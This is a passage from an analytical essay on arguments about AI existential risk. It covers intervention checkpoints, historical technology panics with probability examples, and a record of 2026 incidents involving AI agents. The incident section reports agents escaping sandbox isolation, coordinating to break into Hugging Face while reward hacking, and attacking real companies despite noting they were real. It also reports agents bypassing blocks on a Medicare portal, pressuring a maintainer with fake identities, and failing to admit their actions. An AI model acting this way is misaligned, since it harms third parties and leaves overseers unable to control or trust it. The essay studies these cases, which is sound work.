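A related argument is that a superintelligent system could destroy humanity only after people had passed up many opportunities to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention argument and draws it from statements in books and the press. According to the argument, a catastrophe would require people to build the system, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by intervening at any of these checkpoints.

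The psychologist Steven Pinker relies on the earliest checkpoint, and his advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would want to preserve humanity. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI system was wiping them out and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

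Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are weak, because people who rely on them underestimate what it could do. It could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, or break into weapons systems without anyone granting it access. Before anyone tried to shut it down, it could copy itself to other machines, or make itself so essential to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

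This reply succeeds partly because it uses Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A system that greatly exceeds people in nearly every area, including planning and persuasion, would unsurprisingly get past human guards. The reply shows much less about a system that is somewhat better than people at most tasks and much worse at a few. Late checkpoints might well stop a system like that, and people might learn from the attempt.

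Schmidt's question covers both noticing a problem and stopping it, but even an ordinary company can notice a problem well before it manages to stop it. Knight's staff noticed the problem when the market opened, and they still took 45 minutes to stop it, even though nothing in the software resisted them.

The number of checkpoints is also less reassuring than it looks. If each of five checkpoints has a 20% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is

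$$0.2^5 = 0.032\%$$

A single cause could defeat every checkpoint, for example if nobody recognises that the system is dangerous, or if everybody depends on it too much to switch it off. If there is a 10% chance of such a shared cause, the overall risk is at least 10%, however many checkpoints are added.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. Using this checkpoint requires people to recognise in advance that a system will be dangerous, and to cooperate in not building it. Both are difficult, because developers have found it hard to predict what new models will be able to do, and companies competing for profit have reasons to play down the risks. As evidence, Swoboda and colleagues note that a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but no leading laboratory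 joined the pause.

The letter is weak evidence about what would happen after a visible disaster. It asked companies to stop because of harm that hadn't yet happened, and people have rarely agreed to do that in other cases. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol only after scientists had found the ozone hole. People might act just as firmly after a serious AI accident, but that would be enough only if they could survive the first one, notice it and trace its cause while they could still stop the system.

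## Whether past fears of new technology were excessive

The people who asked for an AI pause in 2023 were warning about harm that hadn't happened. Earlier generations warned about novels, radio and coffee in a similar way, and many of their warnings now look silly. According to the fear-record argument, the fear of AI is therefore probably excessive too. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from an American think tank, takes this view of "generations of fear mongers" who blamed society's ills on everything from books and bicycles to video games and email.

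One serious argument for discounting fear of AI is that the same psychology produces alarm about most important new technologies, and most of the alarms turn out to be wrong. If so, people would be afraid of AI whether or not it was dangerous, and their fear is not evidence of danger.

### Radio, coffee and tobacco

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) discusses Preston's alarm alongside an earlier one about novels and later ones about comics, television, video games and social media.

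Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology spreads among young people, and adults worry about it. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look like champions of children, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no shared theory from studying the last technology. Before they can agree, another technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

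This is good evidence that the psychology behind these fears is constant. Even the claim that this time is different recurs. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America thought radio was worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out."

It is weaker evidence that the warnings were false. In Orben's account, panics usually end because people find something newer to worry about, not because research has settled the question. Preston was probably wrong about radio, but the fact that parents stopped worrying doesn't show that she was. Orben's cases also mostly concern children's leisure, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about technology in general. She thinks the past is often too different from the future to predict what a new technology will do, and that someone will eventually invent harmful ones.

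The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, has compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee, according to a 2025 essay by the blogger algon33. Fortune (2026) reports that he also called warnings of AI doom "extremely destructive" and said that some high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. Their distress is a real harm whether or not the warnings are true.

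Coffee did alarm people. In 1675 Charles II ordered England's coffee houses to close because he thought people met there to spread scandal about his government, but he withdrew the order within two weeks. In 1604 his grandfather, James I, had published an attack on tobacco that called smoking dangerous to the lungs. Tobacco now kills more than seven million people a year. Someone who wanted to make the fear of AI look reasonable could cite James's warning as easily as LeCun cites coffee.

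A single false alarm shows only that false alarms happen. It would be slightly better evidence if it had been drawn at random from all past warnings, but people who cite the warning about coffee choose it because it proved wrong. Some people who worry about AI make the same mistake in reverse. They point out that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story undermines certainty that superhuman AI is impossible, but it doesn't show that it is likely.

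The claim that people generally worry too much about new technology needs evidence that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Counting both requires sorting technologies by whether people feared them and whether they did serious harm.

| | Serious harm | No serious harm found |
|---|---|---|
| **Widely feared** | CFCs after 1974 | Saccharin, irradiated food |
| **Hardly feared** | CFCs before 1974, thalidomide when first sold | Zips, ballpoint pens |

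The fear-record argument draws its examples from the top right of the table, which holds technologies that people feared but that proved harmless. Thalidomide belongs at the bottom left, with harmful technologies that people didn't fear. Its German maker began selling it in 1957 as a remarkably safe sedative, and it injured more than 10,000 babies before doctors identified it as the cause. A technology's place in the table can depend on the date. CFCs appear twice because manufacturers used them for four decades before anyone worried about ozone. Harmless inventions that nobody feared, at the bottom right, are surely the largest group, but nobody keeps a list of them.

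### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most thorough attempt to check the top right of the table concerns regulation. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone claimed that regulators had overreacted to a health or environmental risk, for *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter written for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

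A few books and reports supplied most of the cases. More than a quarter came at least partly from the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The council, a pressure group, complained that scares about technological products had spread just when Americans were healthier and living longer than ever. The sample therefore leans heavily towards warnings that critics thought were baseless.

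Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies where they could, then national ones, then journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
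| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were about saccharin, irradiated food, a maize disease and swine flu. The last two were about natural diseases rather than new technologies.

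In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the rest. Although the warning proved false, Hansen and Tickner doubt that acting on it was clearly wrong, because for all anyone knew at the time, the virus could have killed millions.

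The fear-record argument is about whether warnings were true, and the count does not show that only 4 of the 88 alarms were false. It classifies another 11 only as having led to no regulation. Some of those were plainly false, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. But the 11 also include the alarm about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured so many women that its maker went bankrupt.

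The statistician Louis Anthony Cox raised a more basic objection to the original journal version, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argues that the paper labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, it treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks from dioxin were real. Cox thinks such loose criteria could explain why the paper found so few false alarms.

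The published list gives him some support. Hansen and Tickner count monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk. They also count acid rain as real because it damaged certain sensitive forests, although most American forests showed no known damage at the time. A risk can be real but much smaller than people feared, and the count doesn't separate those cases from the others.

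The standards of proof are also uneven. A case needed good evidence of safety to count as a false alarm, and such evidence is rare. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its class of probable non-carcinogens. Many of the 32 undecided cases may therefore be false alarms that nobody has the evidence to confirm. Counting all 32 as false alarms, along with all 11 unregulated alarms, would raise the total from 4 to 47, just over half the sample.

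Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that there are few true regulatory false alarms. It is safer to conclude only that lists of famous false alarms are not reliable evidence of how often alarms are false. Even in a list that critics of regulation compiled to show overreaction, a good number of the warnings were right, including those about the ozone layer, global warming and second-hand smoke. Some companies have also hired experts to describe real dangers as scares.

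The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample. His book *True Warnings and False Alarms* asks how people can tell early on which warnings to take seriously. According to the magazine *Resources*, he drew 31 public controversies of 1948–1971 from a list that another researcher had already made, so he couldn't favour warnings that failed. Reasonable people still disagree about individual cases. The publisher's summary of the book says research does not support the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia, while Hansen and Tickner class electromagnetic fields as undecided.

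People have also ignored real dangers. The false-alarm chapter comes from *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection in which the European Environment Agency found that only 5 of 34 case studies described precautionary action. The agency estimated that acting late on known hazards had killed millions of people worldwide. But as the title shows, its editors were looking for cases of late action, much as critics of regulation were looking for false alarms. Neither the agency's collection nor the critics' gives the ratio of false alarms to ignored dangers in technology as a whole.

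### How an alarm can be evidence when most alarms are false

As an invented example, suppose a historian did have the whole table for 1,000 new technologies, of which 5% are seriously dangerous. People raise an alarm about 80% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 380 | 420 |
| No alarm | 10 | 570 | 580 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

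More than 90% of the alarms are false, and false alarms outnumber ignored dangers by 38 to 1. Anyone living in this world could fairly say that people worry too much about new technology. Yet an alarm still raises the probability of danger:

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.95} = \frac{40}{420} \approx 9.5\%$$

The probability of danger was 5% before the alarm, so the alarm nearly doubles it. Without an alarm, the probability would have fallen to 10 in 580, or about 1.7%. An alarm is evidence of danger whenever people are more likely to raise it about dangerous technologies than about safe ones, however many false alarms they raise.

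In the careful version of the fear-record argument, people are equally afraid of everything new. If so, they raise alarms at the same rate for dangerous and safe technologies, and an alarm leaves the probability that a technology is dangerous at 5%. So even if the argument is correct, it only cancels whatever the alarm had added to that probability. The probability would fall below 5% only if people were *more* likely to fear safe technologies than dangerous ones, and being equally afraid of everything new gives no reason to expect that.

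Some alarms are also more reliable than others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and specialists who can describe how the harm would happen warn about 80% of the dangerous ones and 4% of the safe ones. They would be right 40 times and wrong 38 times, so a technology they warned about would have about a 51% chance of being dangerous. Counting their warnings together with complaints about radio drama would hide this difference in reliability. People dispute which kind of alarm the warnings about AI resemble, since some leading researchers have issued them while others, such as LeCun, reject them.

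Whether 9.5% is high enough to act on depends on the costs. If a precaution would fully prevent the harm, it is worth taking when

$$0.095 \times \text{harm} > \text{cost of the precaution}$$

so the harm has to be about 10.5 times as large as the cost. Banning radio dramas to spare children some bad dreams would fail this test. The swine flu programme might well have passed it in advance, despite how it turned out. Precautions against AI have costs of their own, including the medical and economic benefits that people would get later or never, so a low bar for alarm doesn't settle what to do.

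### Warnings that prevented the harm

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Before 2000, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that these programs might read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

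Countries such as Italy prepared much less and also had few failures. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, though these countries benefited from software that engineers elsewhere had already repaired.

Nitrites in bacon prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, but they can also react in the body to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. American regulators decided against a ban in the 1970s, partly because it might have increased botulism. In 1978 they instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add compounds that hinder the reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines within a year after a monitoring programme began. The amount of nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell by 80%.

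The report by the American Council on Science and Health later listed nitrites among the great unfounded scares. Hansen and Tickner think the episode looks more like good management. Their evidence shows that producers removed most of a plausible hazard, but it doesn't show how many cancers, if any, this prevented.

Cases like these can distort the count. If 40 of the 380 apparently false alarms in the invented table had been about real dangers that people averted, the share of alarms about real dangers would double, from 9.5% to 19%. Those 40 cases would also support the track-record argument, as does the dam that held because its builder heeded a warning.

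The idea of a self-defeating warning is easy to abuse, since anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the harm. Such a claim is credible only with independent evidence, such as a known mechanism or a comparison with places that ignored the warning. In the case of the ozone layer, the mechanism is known, because chemists can measure what chlorine does to ozone.

### Fears of social change and fears of extinction

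In the 2025 essay "The Doomers Were Right", algon33 argues that many of the warnings people now laugh at were accurate. Plato has Socrates complain that writing would weaken memory, and educated people did stop memorising long poems. Charles II thought coffee houses bred sedition, and in July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before they stormed the Bastille. Textile workers feared that machines would take their jobs, and the number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from roughly 240,000 around 1820 to fewer than 50,000 by 1850.

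The decline of handloom weaving is well documented, but the essay gives no evidence for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The essay also concedes that people who gave warnings often got the details wrong, that the damage was usually smaller than they predicted, and that the benefits were larger. In algon33's view, books, looms and coffee shops were all worth it.

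Whether a past fear was excessive therefore depends on whether we test its prediction of what would happen or its judgment that the result would be bad. The handloom weavers were right that machines would ruin their trade. Most people today would say that cheap cloth was worth it, but they didn't lose their trade to it, and they judge by values that partly grew out of the changes themselves. An ancient Greek who loved recited poetry might find modern life impoverished, and would not obviously be mistaken.

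Many of these changes were side effects, such as the harm looms did to weavers' livelihoods. The essay counts against the fear-record argument because the warnings named real harms. It is mostly compatible with the track-record argument because societies survived those harms, though some of the people harmed never recovered their losses.

People can look back and judge whether a technology was worth the harm it did only if they survive it. Societies had generations to decide what they thought of novels and could have restricted them at any point. After human extinction, nobody would be left to make that judgement. A long list of fears about reading, manners and employment is poor evidence about whether a fear of extinction is excessive.

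A better list would contain past predictions of the end of the world. All of them failed, but if one had come true, nobody would have been left to compile the list. Freitas-Groff's estimates for threatening inventions are based on this kind of record, and even the lowest, 0.61%, would be alarming as a risk of extinction.

### After examining the technical argument

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best-known argument from the record of failed prophecies in a 2016 talk. One of his reasons for doubting the danger from superintelligence was that a very intelligent system might lack ambition, like the cleverest person he had ever met, a roommate who mostly lay around playing video games. Another was that people who take superintelligence seriously come to think that enormous power is at stake and that the world will soon change completely, and similar beliefs have led many religious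 movements astray.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the safety of very capable AI, replied the following year. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* answers the roommate point by arguing that people aren't maximisers, while companies have commercial reasons to build systems that solve more problems more thoroughly. This argument is about what an AI system would do, so evidence about AI systems could show who is right.

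MIRI responds to the second kind of reason that human psychology reveals little about the outside world. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers on that basis, without looking at the engineering, would have lost.

MIRI accepts that it is reasonable to be suspicious of a claim that sounds cranky. But a good argument can "screen off" such surface evidence, which means that once we have assessed the argument, the surface evidence has nothing to add:

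$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{argument, fear}) = P(\text{danger} \mid \text{argument})$$

If an excitable neighbour shouts that a bridge is about to collapse, their temperament is a reason to doubt them, but it no longer matters once an engineer has measured the cracks.

In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, which would have caused human extinction. His fellow physicists settled the question by calculating that the burning air would lose heat faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. They could not have learned this by studying how often people had feared new weapons.

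MIRI also objects that arguments from the record count equally against unusual views that are correct. Suppose the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted that his work would save a billion lives. Hardly anyone in history could have truthfully made that claim, so a person who relied on the record would have dismissed him. This is a good objection to dismissing such claims, but not to giving them a low starting probability. A funder who gave Borlaug a 1% chance of being right could still have paid for his wheat breeding, because a 1% chance of saving a billion lives is worth a great deal.

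A technical argument completely screens off the record only when people can assess the argument reliably. Teller's colleagues could calculate the heat loss from known physics. MIRI accepts that existential risks are among the hardest things to test safely, so people must rely heavily on abstract argument. Such arguments about the future often go wrong in ways their supporters can't see, which is a reason to keep giving the record some weight.

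Suppose someone studies the case for danger from superhuman AI, arrives at a probability of 30%, and gives that judgement a weight of 70%. For the rest, this person falls back on the invented alarm figure of 9.5%:

$$0.7 \times 30\% + 0.3 \times 9.5\% \approx 24\%$$

The record of false alarms lowers the estimate only slightly. A sceptic who starts at 1% and applies the same weights ends up at about 3.6%, so the record raises the sceptic's estimate. People who cite past panics seldom notice that the record can raise an estimate, because they treat the fact that most alarms are false as if it meant that all of them are.

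Even that use of the record concerns how far people should trust their own judgement. It doesn't help predict what an optimiser would damage. MIRI lists five propositions that, if false, would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. None is about how easily people become frightened. They include the claims that a system can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent, and that companies have strong incentives to build systems that roughly maximise an assigned objective.

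Some of the people most worried about AI agree that many past fears of new technology were excessive. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that rushing ahead suits most technologies, since people survive their mistakes and improve the design. They make an exception for superhuman AI because they think the first serious mistake would kill everyone.

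A sceptic can reply that radio's critics also called their case an exception, saying that no lock would keep radio out. But parents could test that claim by switching the radio off. Orben cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued more generally that by the time a technology's harms are plain, so much depends on it that controlling it is slow and expensive. Such control was still possible with radio and even leaded petrol. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for an exception depends on whether control would also be possible with a superhuman system, and the number of earlier panics has no bearing on that.

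## What the side effects of AI agents show so far

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps without a person choosing each step. They are a closer reference class for superhuman optimisers than dam companies or settlers, because they work at machine speed, have no livelihood to lose, and share methods of construction that developers may use for later systems. But they lack the feature that matters most in the dispute, capability far beyond that of people, and their record is short. The best-documented cases of serious harm all date from the spring and summer of 2026.

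### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But some of them escaped their isolation, pooled their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

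METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to find out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

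Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents involved had already obtained their flags by a shortcut, and they had inferred from a public description of the test that the scorer would check how they got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their flags, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

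The cheating was reward hacking, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect of it. OpenAI had meant the isolation to prevent such damage, but the score the agents were pursuing did not rule it out.

The damage was real but modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. According to OpenAI, agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An update to OpenAI's first statement on the incident adds that the agents used four accounts on four other services (OpenAI, 2026).

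Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI locked away the model that was mainly responsible, delayed its largest planned training run and tightened its controls. Replacing a stolen password makes it useless, but a company can't undo the exposure of private data that someone has already read.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and message-board activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, security staff blocked one known route and then rebuilt the service. The people in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and let the tests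 resume. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. Knight Capital made much the same mistake in 2011, when it repaired one faulty system without asking what else could fail in the same way.

Some agents showed restraint. OpenAI quotes written reasoning in which agents called the attack unethical and left, and some agents on the board acted to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent paused because it had no authority to harm a real company, but carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO". Refusals did little good because the attack didn't need every agent's consent. By the usual account, one officer's refusal was enough on the Soviet submarine in 1962, but at Hugging Face hundreds of other agents could continue after one left.

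### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which the model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups the six runs into three incidents, each involving a different organisation and a different model.

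The task was again to find a flag, this time by breaking into a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests, the models did have internet access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of the company's working data. This happened in four separate runs.
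- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them, at a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped without prompting once it concluded that the target was real.

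This is partly like a demolition crew being sent to the wrong address by its employer, but a crew that found furniture in the house would normally phone the office. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 identified the system as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack. Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded, partly because the machines' date was 2026, that the environment must be staged.

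The registry's security systems removed the package. When Anthropic published its account, it was helping two of the organisations repair the damage and still trying to reach the third. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, a description that fits the misconfiguration better than it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour afterwards. It is tentatively encouraged that the newest model stopped, but that happened in only one run, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

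### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was doing a much more ordinary task on 18 June, researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. A statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around the blocks and opened non-public files. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

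OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The government opened a forensic investigation, and the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site.

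This case did the least harm of the three, but it may be the most relevant to ordinary use, because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything and people give agents research questions like this one every day. The agent treated a refusal as an obstacle to the task, as agents did in the *OSWorld 2.0* tests when something blocked them.

### An incident at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. It asked agents to break into a simulated network and ran the test 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

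AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because somebody was watchful.

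The instructions were partly at fault. They named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but according to OpenAI, the instructions didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also implied that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

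AISI isolated the machines and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted.

### How long the harm went unnoticed

| Case | Event | Discovery | Victim informed | Public disclosure | Event to discovery | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 13–16 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | Found it first | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 2–5 days, or 9 for OpenAI | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI |
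| Anthropic, earliest run | April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 12–16 weeks | 13–17 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 23 September | 6–11 weeks | 14 weeks |
| UK institute | 25 July | 28 July | Before publication | August | 3 days | 1–5 weeks |

In the two fast cases, someone was monitoring the systems while the agents were active. Hugging Face used AI tools to sort its security alerts, and AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a machine. In the two slow cases, the developer found the harm by reviewing old records. Neither of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, and the Australian government learned of its breach from OpenAI.

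The discoveries also depended on one another. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a wider search prompted by the Hugging Face incident. Without the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's findings and the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden for much longer. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe. The Medicare breach was milder, so that may still be true, but the breach had happened 40 days earlier and OpenAI did not yet know about it.

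People were also slow to act after discovery. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August and told the government on 10 September. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took another five days to report it to the country's cybersecurity centre. The public heard on 23 September, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He thought OpenAI had taken far too long, but emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays within the government too.

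Stopping the actor was therefore the easiest step in correcting a side effect in these cases, and noticing the harm was usually the hardest. Better monitoring should help. OpenAI calculates that the system it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. However, OpenAI calculated how early the warning would have come after learning what the agents had done, and a monitor may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before.

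### How often agents exceed their task

Incidents show that something can happen, but not how often. Tests that count unrequested or forbidden actions come closest to giving a rate. In July AISI reported that every model it had tested on cyber tasks sometimes took out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates for two of those models and adds that, when questioned, models often failed to admit what they had done.

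In September AISI compared two OpenAI models in a full simulation, again with the filters off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports how often each model completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets. The table lists these figures alongside those from the earlier office tests in *Task Success Is Not Enough* and from the two sets of incidents for which the numbers of runs and failures are both known.

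| Setting | What counted | Models | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | Unauthorised change | 11 models together | 15.2% |
| UK cyber tests reported in July | Attempted out-of-scope or prohibited action | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| UK tests with live internet | Unsanctioned action on the internet | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (20.9%) |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (2.9%) |
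| | | Five other models together | 0 of 44 |
| UK simulation reported in September | Completed out-of-scope attack | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| Anthropic's review | Unauthorised access to a real organisation | Claude models | 6 of 141,006 (0.004%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears three times, with rates of 12.6%, 2.9% and 6.3%. The tasks, instructions and definition of a violation differ across the three. A rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and it makes little sense to ask how often agents cause side effects in general.

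The choice of denominator matters just as much. The 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but 58% of the roughly 1,200 that took part in the message board. The share of all launched agents is low partly because most never found the board. Anthropic's rate of one run in 23,500 is low for a similar reason, since most of its agents probably never had cause to look beyond the simulation.

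The runs are also not independent. In the UK incident, one agent left instructions that later agents found and followed, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. The 700 agents at Hugging Face continually influenced one another, so in a statistical bound they count as closer to one case than to 700.

### Why two models do not make a trend

GPT-6 Astra is newer and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rate in the September simulation was more than four times as high. Two models are too few to establish that side effects get worse as capability rises, since any difference between their rates would look like a trend. Astra and Sol also differ in their training, and one comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

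The figures also count completed attacks, which take skill as well as a willingness to overstep. The completion rate is the share of runs in which the model attempts an attack, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed:

$$\text{completed} = \text{attempted} \times \text{success rate}$$

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and that Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. The completion rates would be 6.4% and 29.2%, almost exactly the reported figures, even though both models were equally inclined to attack. The difference between inclination and skill matters for predicting how later models will behave, because training that makes a model less inclined to overstep might not offset a large gain in skill.

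OpenAI, however, says that in realistic browsing and office tests, Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions, such as losing data or getting around controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent results, which appear in a longer technical document. OpenAI has an interest in the favourable result, and Socket may have an interest in the unfavourable ones because it sells software security.

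Both results could be correct. A model trained to be careful with office files may still overstep when its task is to attack something and the permitted targets are hard to reach. Socket also reports that Astra sometimes asked for permission in these simulations and then carried on without an answer. Asking for permission is a human habit, but it gives people no more control if the agent doesn't wait for a reply.

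### Whether the record is reassuring

A defender of the track-record argument can cite much of this evidence. In every case the harm was limited, and people stopped it and repaired most of it. Nobody is known to have been injured. Small failures came first, as Rohin Shah expected, and developers learned from them. OpenAI paused some of its training at considerable cost, Anthropic searched its records because of another company's mistake, and AISI tightened its rules on internet access.

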